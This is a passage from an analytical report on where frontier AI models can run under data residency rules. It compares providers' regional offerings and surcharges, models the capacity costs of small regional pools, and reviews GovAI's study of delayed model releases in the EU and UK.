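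Providers define their regions differently. OpenAI's "Europe" includes Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft's EU data zone processes requests only in EU member states, although customers can deploy some models to it from Microsoft's Norwegian and Swiss regions. Google's EU endpoint excludes Switzerland and Britain. AWS recommends geographic inference for data residency, but for Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, Canada shares a geography with the United States. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the possible destinations for a Canadian customer's requests as the customer's own region, Virginia, Ohio and Oregon.

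Providers also differ in how they handle requests for unavailable options. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request names a location that the customer's administrator has ruled out, or if it specifies a location for a model older than Claude 4.6. The API's responses also include where inference ran, which an auditor can check.

Google advises customers with location requirements not to use its global endpoint, because they cannot control or know which region receives a request (Hamamoto, 2026, *Vertex AI in the Tokyo Region*). Customers can block the endpoint with an organization-wide policy, but Google does not treat that policy as a residency commitment.

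Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, lets administrators override the regional limit for some models. According to the August 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*, an administrator in the EU could switch on Gemini 3.6 Flash by accepting a warning that Google would route the model's traffic globally. A hospital that had chosen the EU for everything else would then be sending some prompts wherever Google had capacity, including outside the EU.

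### The newest models in the United States and Europe

In late November 2026, OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra among the models eligible for data residency on its API. It offers residency for the two 6.1 models only in the United States and Europe. Astra also seems to support European residency at standard speed, since OpenAI rules out only the faster modes for it there. However, OpenAI doesn't mention Astra when it names four other models that support European residency at standard speed.

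OpenAI's lists did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which had come out in the middle of the month. The lists also cover US residency, so companies that had to keep inference in the United States were also waiting for them. Both models appear in *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)*, a catalog from the reseller EUrouter of models it accesses through Microsoft's EU data zone. A reseller's catalog is weaker evidence than a table from Microsoft, but the listing is plausible because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and can offer one in a region before OpenAI does so directly.

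The gap between the models Microsoft offers in Europe and in the US has varied. In its tables from June 2026, GPT-5.5, then about six weeks old, was available for pay-per-use in both the US and EU data zones. But the EU zone lacked GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and both smaller versions of GPT-5.4, all of which the US zone had. Microsoft then offered GPT-5.6 in both global and data-zone deployments on launch day. GPT-6 Astra was more restricted at first. Microsoft released it through a limited access program, and the launch prices StorageReview reported were for global processing and the US data zone.

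The availability of Google's newest models within Europe has also been inconsistent. According to the August version of Google's Gemini Enterprise page, EU customers could use Gemini 3.6 Flash only through global routing, while approved American customers could keep it in the United States. Its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had storage and inference in both the EU and the United States. Gemini 4 Neon does too, according to a later version of the Google Cloud page.

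American customers have had the same problem. In April 2026, a customer that handles US health data wrote in a post on Google's developer forum, *US Regions critical (not global endpoint)*, that Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 had only a global endpoint. This generally ruled the models out because the customer needed US data residency. The customer asked whether Google would let customers choose regions for its best models again.

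Europeans who want Claude to run only in their own region have to buy it from another company. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two options for where inference runs on its own API, the United States or anywhere, and offers storage only in the United States. The storage setting also determines where Anthropic converts images and runs code for the customer. The German hospital could therefore use Anthropic's API only if it could lawfully send its discharge letters to the United States.

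According to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, Amazon and Google offered regional processing of Claude in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region in late November 2026, but only Amazon offered it in Canada. Microsoft offered it in the United States, with Europe "coming soon". The page lists Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the models that customers can use regionally, and does not mention Fable, the more capable line.

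That omission matters because Fable's regional options on Bedrock have changed between versions. In June, AWS offered American and European geographic options for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it supports geographic inference only for customers who call from the United States or Canada. Those who call from Frankfurt, Paris, London, Tokyo or the UAE get global routing. The only in-region option is in GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for American government work. Customers using the European option would therefore have lost it by upgrading to 5.1. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes Fable 5.2, from 9 November, as generally available on Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry, but that doesn't mean it is available in every region those platforms serve.

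In July 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available on Microsoft Foundry. Customers could deploy it in Sweden, but only with global routing, so a request sent to a Swedish endpoint could be processed in the United States. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected reactions from social media. Someone who works with a large Dutch bank wrote that the bank does not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. An IT architect at an outpatient cancer service wrote that it uses OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud because guaranteed EU inference is "a key compliance requirement", and asked whether Claude would offer the same. These comments are anecdotes, but they match Microsoft's documentation, which listed no European data zone for Claude.

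When Google introduced multi-region endpoints for Claude in April 2026, Lyall and Li listed only the newest model, Opus 4.7, as supported. They listed six older models as coming soon, while the global endpoint already supported ten models. A European customer could use the latest Opus through a multi-region endpoint but would have had to wait to run a cheaper or older Claude model that way.

### The United Arab Emirates in 2026

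The UAE is the only place outside the United States and Europe where OpenAI offers regional inference. The June and October versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT help page, together with the November API guide, show what happened to the models there.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI models with inference in the UAE | OpenAI's newest flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | GPT-5.2 (snapshot of December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
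| Late October | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in ChatGPT | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Late November | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on the API | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |

In early June, OpenAI ran only GPT-5.2 in the country, for both ChatGPT and the API. That model was almost six months old, and GPT-5.5 had been out for about six weeks. By late October, OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. It may have added GPT-5.5 at any time between the two versions of the page, so its delay was between about six weeks and six months.

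Luna is newer than GPT-5.5, but it is the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Microsoft recommends it for fast, high-volume work and recommends Sol for the most demanding tasks. An Emirati ministry that wanted help with a hard legal analysis in October would probably have used GPT-5.5, which was then six months old. GPT-5.2 had been the same age in June. New models had arrived in the UAE since June, but OpenAI had also released others elsewhere.

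Features in the UAE also fell behind. In June, ChatGPT customers with UAE inference could not generate images or search OpenAI's internal index of web content. By October they also lacked improved memory, ChatGPT Work and the voice service GPT-Live. They still had standard memory, and those with the older Advanced Voice service could keep using it. They could also use ordinary web search, but it sends queries to an outside company. A ministry that turned it off to keep its queries in the country would have no web search.

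Customers need OpenAI's approval to use the region, and must also meet the retention conditions that apply everywhere outside the United States. They also have to check where each service runs inference. OpenAI offers its Decisions API, which uses the newer GPT-6 Luna, in all ten storage regions, but runs inference for it only in the United States and Europe. The ministry could therefore use the service in the UAE region and still send its prompts abroad.

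The other providers offered less in June. Microsoft's only pay-per-use models with regional processing in the UAE were Whisper, which transcribes speech, and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. Neither can write a summary. Customers there could call GPT-5.4 through Microsoft only with global routing.

### Rules that name a single country

Requiring data to stay in Germany or Britain rules out far more models than requiring it to stay in Europe. In Microsoft's June tables, the newest pay-per-use model with processing in a single region was GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and it ran only in Sweden and the United States. The region around Frankfurt had only an embedding model. The German hospital could have used GPT-5.5 if its letters could be processed anywhere in the EU, but if they had to stay in Germany, Microsoft's pay-per-use service had no model that could summarize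 them.

Britain is outside the EU data zone. For a British hospital that had to keep inference in the country, the newest pay-per-use model that could write a summary was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. The only alternative was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Canada, Japan and Australia were in the same position. (Microsoft also sells reserved capacity, under separate tables.)

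Google offers more within single countries, though usually not its latest models. Gemini 4 Neon is available in Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and Britain only through the global region. In August, Gemini Enterprise customers in all of these countries except Canada could use Gemini 3.5 Flash within their own country. Canadian customers could choose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

Canadian developers who build on Google's API faced a related problem when Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Flash would reach the end of its normal lifecycle in October 2026. In August, the developer of a family wellness application posted *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* on Google's forum. The application has to keep Gemini's processing in Canada, but the recommended replacements appeared to run only in the United States, in the EU or globally.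 The developer asked which model would replace Gemini 2.5 Flash in Canada and whether the old model would stay available there until then. If Google offers no replacement in Canada, customers like this one will eventually have to change supplier or drop the requirement.

Google publishes one table of the models that customers can call from each region and another of the models whose processing it commits to keep in a given territory. Hamamoto, of the Japanese company TIMEWELL, checked both tables for Tokyo in September 2026. Seven Google models were callable in Tokyo and eight entries carried a commitment to process in Japan, but the two lists overlapped only in part. One widely used embedding model was callable in Tokyo with no commitment to process in Japan. A company that checked only its chatbot's model could overlook this gap, even though the tool that searches its internal documents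 may use the embedding model.

The commitment could also depend on how much text the customer sends. Google committed to processing Gemini 2.5 Flash requests of up to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in Japan, but did not extend this to the configuration that accepts a million tokens. A hospital that moved from summarizing single letters to whole patient histories might lose the commitment without changing the model or the address.

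All seven of Google's Asia-Pacific regions lacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Tokyo also had no Claude models. Hamamoto reads this as a decision to run new models from a few sites while processors are scarce, rather than as neglect of Japan. The absence of Gemini 3.8 Flash from the regions outside Japan supports that reading.

### Missing tools and excluded previews

A customer may be able to use a model in the required country but still lack some of the product's features. Providers generally leave new features out of their residency commitments until they say otherwise. OpenAI excludes ChatGPT features in alpha or beta testing, and treats every later feature as ineligible unless OpenAI's help page names it. It disables unsupported features in workspaces with residency. Google Cloud's *Locations for machine learning services* excludes experimental and preview features from the commitment to store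 and process data only in the chosen region, so an employee who tries a preview feature may be sending data outside that region.

Some of these gaps close over time. In June OpenAI excluded Codex, its coding agent, from data residency altogether, but by October it supported the app and the command-line tool and excluded only the web version. Microsoft's model router, which picks a suitable model for each request, ran in two regions, one in Virginia and one in Sweden, until August 2026. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that Microsoft then extended it to 28 regions for global deployments and 21 for data zones.

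Other features still require global routing. According to the August version of Google's page, Gemini Enterprise customers could use video generation and answers grounded in Google Search only in the global region. The newest image models were also global-only, although customers in the US and EU could generate images with older ones. A hospital that kept everything in the EU could still draft and illustrate patient leaflets, but it could not have the assistant check a drug warning through Google Search.

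Regional customers occasionally get features that global customers don't. In the global region, Gemini Enterprise did not offer encryption with customer-managed keys or Model Armor, a tool that screens prompts and replies. Google still recommends the global region to customers with no legal or security reason to avoid it, because it has faster responses, the latest models and the newest features.

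The type of subscription can matter as much as the country. When Google (2026) extended its regional controls to the Gemini app in June, customers on the Enterprise Plus and Frontline Plus plans got both storage and processing in their region. Schools and universities on the two included education plans got only regional storage. A teaching hospital could therefore have different data residency for its clinical and university sides, even if both use the same app.

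### The newest model in each place

Saying that a model is "not available" in a country can mean several things. Customers whose inference is set to the UAE cannot use GPT-6 Astra. A customer in Frankfurt can call Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, but only with global routing, which may be acceptable for a public leaflet but not for a patient's letter. GPT-5.5 runs in the UAE, but ChatGPT there lacks image generation and several other tools.

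For each offer, the table lists the newest model whose inference the provider limits to the named place. "Global only" means customers can call the models in that row, but the provider may process requests in any country. "Storage only" means the provider stores data in the named place but may run inference elsewhere. The rows have different dates, so an older model in one row does not prove that the provider is behind today.

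| Provider and date | United States | EU | Britain | Canada | Japan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, late November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Storage only | Storage only | Storage only | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Anthropic's own API, late 2026 | Claude 4.6 and later models | Global only | Global only | Global only | Global only | Global only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, from September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Global only | Global only | Fable 5.1, processed in Canada or the US | Global only | Global only |
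| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry, pay-per-use, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | Embeddings and transcription |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise, August 2026 for single countries and late 2026 for the US and EU | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | No in-country region |

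## Why confining a model to one region costs more

Customers who find a suitable model in their region usually pay about 10 percent more to keep inference there. This premium hardly varies with the size of the region, but the provider's costs probably do. A pool of processors that serves one small country needs more spare capacity per request than one that serves the world, and it has room for fewer models.

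### What providers charge

Providers charge by the token, and Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard rate for US-only inference on Claude 4.6 and later models. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the multiplier covers input, output and cached text, including at the higher rates for fast mode. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, adds 10 percent for regional processing of eligible models released since 5 March 2026. GPT-5.2, the oldest of OpenAI's models in the UAE, came out before that date, so the surcharge does not apply to it.

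Google's surcharge for non-global routing took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers generally available models from Gemini 3 onward. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Neon at $3 for input and $15 for output with global routing, and at $3.30 and $16.50 without it. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists a premium of 10 percent for in-region and geographic inference, and 20 percent in GovCloud. Microsoft says its data zones cost 10 percent more than its global deployments.

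| Service | Option | Surcharge over global routing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | United States only | 10% |
| OpenAI's API | Regional processing | 10% |
| Gemini on Google's platform | Any non-global endpoint | 10% |
| Claude on Google's platform | Regional or multi-region endpoint | 10% |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | In-region or geographic | 10% |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | GovCloud | 20% |
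| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Data zone | 10% |

According to Anthropic, these premiums began on Bedrock and Google's platform with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, in the autumn of 2025. The older Sonnet 4 costs the same on Bedrock with or without global routing.

OpenAI is less clear about what customers pay in regions where it offers only local storage. Its price list refers to regional processing, but in its data guide OpenAI applies the surcharge to "data residency endpoints", which appear to include Canada's. A Canadian hospital might therefore pay the surcharge even though GPUs abroad process its files.

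### One month's bill

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to summarize 100,000 documents a month. Each request has 4,000 tokens of input and produces 1,000 tokens of output, including any billed reasoning. The monthly total is 400 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens.

| Model | Global price per million tokens (input / output) | Bill with global routing | Bill with inference confined |
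|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1,800 | $1,980 (US or Europe) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $2,700 | $2,970 (US or EU) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $7,200 | $7,920 (US) |

An extra $180 or even $720 a month is unlikely to change what an organization of this size does. The choice of model affects the bill far more, since Fable costs four times as much as Sol. The group could also save more than the surcharge by waiting longer for its summaries, because Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing. The US-only Fable bill would then fall to $3,960 a month.

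A European customer may pay more if it buys through a reseller. EUrouter charges $2.40 and $12 for GPT-6.1 Sol in Microsoft's EU data zone, which would bring the bill to $2,160, 20 percent above OpenAI's global price. Microsoft says its own uplift is 10 percent, so the rest may be the reseller's margin.

Customized models can cost much more to confine to one region. Google charges the base model's price for a tuned model on its global endpoint, and one and a half times that price on any other endpoint.

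### Small pools need more spare capacity

Requests arrive irregularly, so a provider needs more capacity than the average load. In a large pool, a busy moment for some customers tends to coincide with a quiet one for others. The usual estimate of how much spare capacity a pool needs is the square-root staffing rule, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain for systems such as call centers and cloud data centers:

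servers needed ≈ R + b√R

R is the average load, measured in busy servers. The provider picks b according to how rarely it wants requests to wait. A "server" here means anything that handles one job at a time. For AI models, this is roughly one slot on a machine, because one copy of a model can work on tens of requests at once.

The square root appears because, when requests arrive independently, random fluctuations grow with the square root of the average load. A load that averages 10,000 typically varies by about 100, or 1 percent, while one that averages 25 varies by about 5, or 20 percent. With b = 2, the provider keeps spare capacity equal to twice the typical fluctuation, and roughly 2 percent of requests have to wait. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues note that this estimate is probably too low because it ignores the slowdown once a queue has formed.

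| Average load | Servers needed with b = 2 | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | 40% |
| 100 | 120 | 20% |
| 1,000 | about 1,063 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 2% |

A provider that split the load of 10,000 into ten separate pools of 1,000 would need about 10,630 servers, 4 percent more than with a single pool. A pool of 25 would need 37 percent more servers per request than the pool of 10,000. The rule works reasonably well even at that size. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), which uses it to decide how many nurses to employ, notes that such approximations are accurate even for small systems.

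These numbers illustrate the principle and do not describe any provider's fleet. Real requests to AI models are harder to plan for than the rule assumes, because one may finish within seconds while another runs for tens of seconds and uses several gigabytes of GPU memory.

### Regions are busy at different hours

The daily cycle can matter more than random fluctuation. For example, three regions eight hours apart might each have a load of 1,000 during their eight busiest hours, 400 during the next eight and 100 overnight. A provider that serves each region separately needs about 1,063 servers in each, or 3,190 in total. The combined load is always 1,500, so if requests can move freely between regions, about 1,580 servers are enough.

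In *SkyLB*, Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) analyzed requests from five regions in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The load in each region varied over the day by a factor of 2.88 to 32.64, while the combined load varied by a factor of only 1.29. Reserving enough GPUs for the combined peak cost 40.5 percent less than reserving enough for each region's own peak. The researchers then built a system that serves requests locally when it can and sends the overflow to other regions. In their tests, it cut the total serving cost by 25 percent.

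Sending requests abroad works better for AI models than for most web services. A model often takes several seconds to reply, so a detour of up to 200 milliseconds to another region adds little to the wait. The same detour would be very noticeable for a web page, which may take tens of milliseconds to process.

A provider could also rent extra GPUs just for the busy hours. Xia and colleagues quote Amazon's price for a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs as $37.56 an hour on a three-year reservation and $98.32 an hour on demand. At those prices, renting on demand is cheaper only if the provider needs the machine for less than about nine hours a day. Other companies in the region are likely to want the same machines at the same time.

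The comparison between separate and shared pools overstates the cost of most residency rules, because these rules stop requests from leaving a region but not from entering it. If half the load in each of the three regions must stay there and the other half can go anywhere, each region needs about 545 servers to cover the peak of its confined load. The total of 1,635 is also enough for the worldwide load, and it is only about 4 percent more than would be needed if all requests could go anywhere. When European offices close, GPUs in Europe can process requests from California. A sovereign cloud that accepts only domestic customers cannot use its idle machines this way.

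Shared capacity may explain why a surcharge of 10 percent is enough in large markets. But the price lists do not break the surcharge down, and part of it may reflect what customers are willing to pay, since those legally required to keep data in a territory have few alternatives. Anthropic charges it even in the United States, where a separate pool of capacity should be large enough to run efficiently.

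### Each model needs a minimum fleet

In practice, a provider has to add capacity one whole copy of the model at a time, rather than one slot at a time as the staffing rule assumes, and a large model does not fit on one GPU. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a machine with eight H100s. Each request needs working memory as well. A provider using these machines would need two of them, or 16 GPUs, for a single copy.

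DeepSeek's own setup is much larger. Its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, gives a minimum of 32 GPUs for processing prompts and 320 for generating replies. Spreading the model over so many GPUs makes it efficient under heavy traffic, which a small country may not have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish equivalent figures for their frontier models.

Suppose a region has 256 GPUs, each copy of a model takes 16, and the provider keeps one spare copy of every model in case a machine fails. The region can then hold 16 copies, which is enough for at most eight models. If the most popular model needs ten copies and a spare, only two others fit. To add a new model, the provider has to buy more machines or retire an old model that customers may still depend on.

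A copy with few users is also expensive to run. For every token it generates, the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, but it can use the same reading for all the requests it is processing together, known as a batch. The effect on cost can be very large. Suppose the $37.56 machine runs one copy of a model that generates 50 tokens a second for each request:

| Requests in the batch | Machine cost per million output tokens |
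|---|---|
| 1 | $209 |
| 10 | $21 |
| 40 | $5.20 |

This calculation is simplified, because each reply slows down somewhat as the batch grows. Even so, generating a million output tokens on a machine that handles one request at a time would cost several times the $44 that Anthropic charges for that many from Fable 5.2 in the United States.

### What this predicts for small countries

Each model in each territory needs its own pool of servers, so offering more models requires more spare capacity. A country with an average load of 25 servers needs 35 if everyone uses the same model. If customers divide equally among five models, each model needs about ten servers, or 50 in total, which is twice the average load. A provider therefore has good reason to offer only a few models in a small country and to prefer small ones that fit on fewer GPUs.

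OpenAI's offer in the UAE fits this prediction. It runs three text models there, including the small GPT-5.6 Luna. By comparison, 36 models are eligible for its batch service, which has regional processing only in the United States and Europe. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI does not publish how many GPUs it has in the UAE. It also kept GPT-5.2 there when it added the two newer models, so it evidently had room for all three.

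Flat surcharges make it more likely that some models will be missing from a region. A provider that charges 10 percent extra everywhere cannot raise its price to cover the higher cost of a small region, but it can leave out the models that would lose money there. Customers may also run into capacity limits more often because, as Lyall and Li warn, the availability of a regional endpoint depends on that region's capacity alone.

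Neighboring countries can reduce the extra cost by allowing data to be processed in each other's territory. In Zurich, AWS introduced routing across several regions almost a year after it first offered generative models there. A Swiss bank whose rules allow processing in the EU can use the combined capacity of those regions, and AWS charges nothing for geographic routing beyond the Zurich price. Pooling capacity this way mainly evens out random fluctuations in demand rather than daily peaks, because European offices are busy at much the same time.

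The penalty also shrinks as demand grows. If the load in a small country rose from 25 to 2,500, the spare capacity it needs would fall from 40 percent to 4 percent. A residency rule that is expensive when few people use AI could become fairly cheap later, unless new models need so many more GPUs that the minimum fleet grows as well.

This arithmetic leaves out local prices, which Microsoft says also depend on the cost of land, labor and energy. It also leaves out other possible causes of delay, since a provider may have to wait for a security certification or for chips, or may see too little demand to justify a launch. In Europe, customers of Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock had only global routing. Small pools are unlikely to be the main reason, because the EU market is large enough to keep many GPUs busy, so some of these other causes must matter there.

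## How often new models reach Europe late, and why

A developer may also keep a model out of Europe for a time, even if it has spare processors there. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It reports that 11 percent came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7 percent in the UK.

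### What the study counted

The study measures delays relative to the United States, and the choice of baseline affects how long a delay looks. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023, to most other countries in May and to the EU in July. Xataka On, a technology news site, puts Europe's wait at two months, which is correct if counted from May, but the wait was almost four months from the American launch.

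GovAI reports 68 delays and non-releases in total. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 and seven percent is about 26, which add up to 68 allowing for rounding, so the researchers probably counted a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets. If so, between 41 and 68 different models were affected.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case, and they call the results tentative. They attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three presumably had no clear cause.

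Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. It seems to have delayed image, audio and live video releases more than text releases. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they applied for only the last ten months of the period studied.

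Of the four companies, Meta had the highest rate of late or missing releases, at about 26 percent in the EU and about 15 percent in Britain. The combined EU rate for the other three must therefore be below 11 percent.

These percentages count a minor model the same as a flagship, so the researchers also checked how long Europeans waited for the best model of the day, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days, and only for the web version.

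### Claude 3 Opus in the browser

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, and European developers could use it through the API the same day. But people in the EU could not use it in Claude.ai, Anthropic's web app, until the app launched there on 14 May 2024. Britons had been able to use the app since July 2023.

Europe therefore had the model from the first day but lacked Anthropic's consumer service. Data protection law may have made that service harder to launch. A company that runs a consumer app usually decides how to use people's data and is directly responsible to them under the GDPR. A business that builds on an API takes on much of that responsibility for its own users. The German hospital could have connected its software to Opus in March, if it could lawfully send its letters to the United States, but a doctor who wanted to try Opus in a browser at home would have had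 to wait until May.

### Meta's multimodal models

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications in May 2024 about its plan to train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. Users who objected had to fill in a form. Privacy groups complained, and in June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead EU regulator.

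In July Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. According to Xataka On, a company representative complained that European regulators "take much longer to interpret existing laws" than those elsewhere. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, which has a very similar data protection law.

Llama 3.2 followed in September 2024, with small text models, which Europeans could use, and two larger models that could also read images. Meta's terms denied the image-reading models to individuals living in the EU and companies based there, although Europeans could use other companies' products that contained them. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta again left Europe out when it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

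Llama models are open-weight, so a German hospital could technically have run the larger Llama 3.2 models on its own server without any patient's scan leaving the building, but Meta's terms did not allow it. The dispute behind those terms was about the data Meta used to train its models, so the hospital could not resolve it by keeping its own data on site.

### Siri AI on the iPhone

Markeviciute (2026) writes that a growing number of companies also delay or withhold individual features in the EU. Apple, for example, attributed one delay to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. On 8 June 2026 it introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said that EU users would get Siri AI on Macs and on its headset, but not with that year's iPhone and iPad software. Stan (2026)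 noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date for iPhones and iPads.

The DMA requires Apple to give rivals access to its platform on equal terms. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Apple said the European Commission's interpretation would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. Apple had designed a solution and planned to introduce it gradually over 18 months, but the Commission rejected the proposals. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, and that nothing in the DMA stopped it from launching new products.

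Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the talks as "constructive", but Siri AI remained blocked on EU iPhones. In August the Commission published its account of the dispute, which *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) describes as quite different from Apple's.

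Apple withheld Siri AI from the iPhone and iPad, whose operating systems the Commission has designated under the DMA, but not from the Mac, whose operating system it has not designated. This supports part of Apple's explanation, that the law influenced the decision, as it evidently did. It is harder to tell whether Apple was unable to comply in time or preferred not to.

The GovAI figures do not include this case because Apple is not among the four companies studied. An iPhone owner in Munich could still install OpenAI's or Google's app, so the delay postponed one way of using AI on a phone but did not block access to frontier models.

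### Using personal data and keeping it in Europe

The delays in the GovAI study came mostly from rules about using personal data, which are separate from rules about where to keep it. To train a model on Europeans' posts, whether in Dublin or in Virginia, a company needs a legal basis, such as their consent or a legitimate interest that their rights do not override. The GDPR sets additional conditions for transferring data abroad. Neither building more data centers in Europe nor repealing data localization laws would have settled Meta's dispute over its training data.

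A model can also count as on time in the study and still be unusable for a customer who needs a regional endpoint. GovAI treats API access to Claude 3 Opus as simultaneous in the EU and the United States, but Anthropic still offers no European inference on its own API.

Public release and data-zone availability diverged again in early 2026. GovAI found no delays to public releases in the EU between January and May. But in June, Microsoft's EU data zone still lacked three OpenAI models that had been released in those months and were available in its US zone.

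In a later example, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with no European residency option, according to The AI Downside's critical blog post *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026). OpenAI seems to have offered one by late November, so a hospital that needed it may have waited up to 12 weeks. Customers can use a model with global routing even if it has no residency option, so the lack of one does not support the post's conclusion that Astra "didn't reach Europe at all".

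For customers who need European inference, such as the German hospital, the share of late or missing models is therefore probably a good deal higher than the study's 11 percent.

### How far regulation explains the delays

The evidence that regulation caused a delay is strongest when it does not depend on the company's own account. CEPA reports, for example, that Google postponed Bard's European launch after the Irish Data Protection Commission expressed concerns. Google then gave users more information and more control over their data before launching Bard there.

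Often the main public explanation for a delay comes from the company itself, which may have reasons to blame regulation. It may want looser rules, or prefer not to admit that it is short of processors or that its product is not ready. Lawmakers also hear these explanations. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* reports that the European Parliament is considering the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that would make data rules more workable for AI developers. But a company in private talks with a regulator may say nothing in public, and researchers would then miss some regulatory causes.

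Press reports can make a company's explanation sound more certain than it is. TechRepublic attributes the late arrival in Europe of Apple Intelligence, Apple's earlier set of AI features, to regulatory uncertainty about the DMA. But before the features launched there, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) wrote that the link between the delay and the DMA "remains unclear".

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was not available in the EU or Britain at its debut, which Fortune (2025) presented as the latest result of their regulations. OpenAI launched it in both places at the end of February 2025, less than three months later, without any major change in the law. Regulation may have slowed the launch while OpenAI worked out how to comply, but it did not make the product unlawful.

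GovAI's broad conclusion would hold even if the researchers had misjudged a fair number of cases. They attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and at least 23 of those attributions would have to be wrong for regulation to be the main cause in fewer than half. The exact total of 56 is less certain.

Britain had fewer delays than the EU, even though it kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving. GovAI attributes this to the EU enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they apply to language models. Britain has one data protection regulator, whereas in the EU, regulators in other member states can object to draft decisions by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead with training on British users' posts over the coming months, but it did not start using EU users' posts until May 2025.

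Other differences could also explain part of the gap of about 15 releases. A product for Britain can launch in English alone, and missing language support was one of the non-regulatory causes GovAI found. Britain is also outside the DMA and the AI Act, although GovAI found no strong evidence that either had delayed the models it counted.

Even a delay that regulation clearly caused may be worthwhile. The civil society groups in TechRepublic's article argue that safety comes first. Europeans also got better information and controls with Bard. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays as one factor when they design and apply AI rules.

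### Fewer delays in 2026, and the start of enforcement

Delays generally became less common over the eight years and fell to zero in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this happened because developers had grown from research organizations into businesses with experienced compliance teams and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

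The count of zero covers only public releases. In the same period, developers gave several models only to selected organizations, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A European company could lack access to such a model even if it had access to every public release. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and the widely available Fable.

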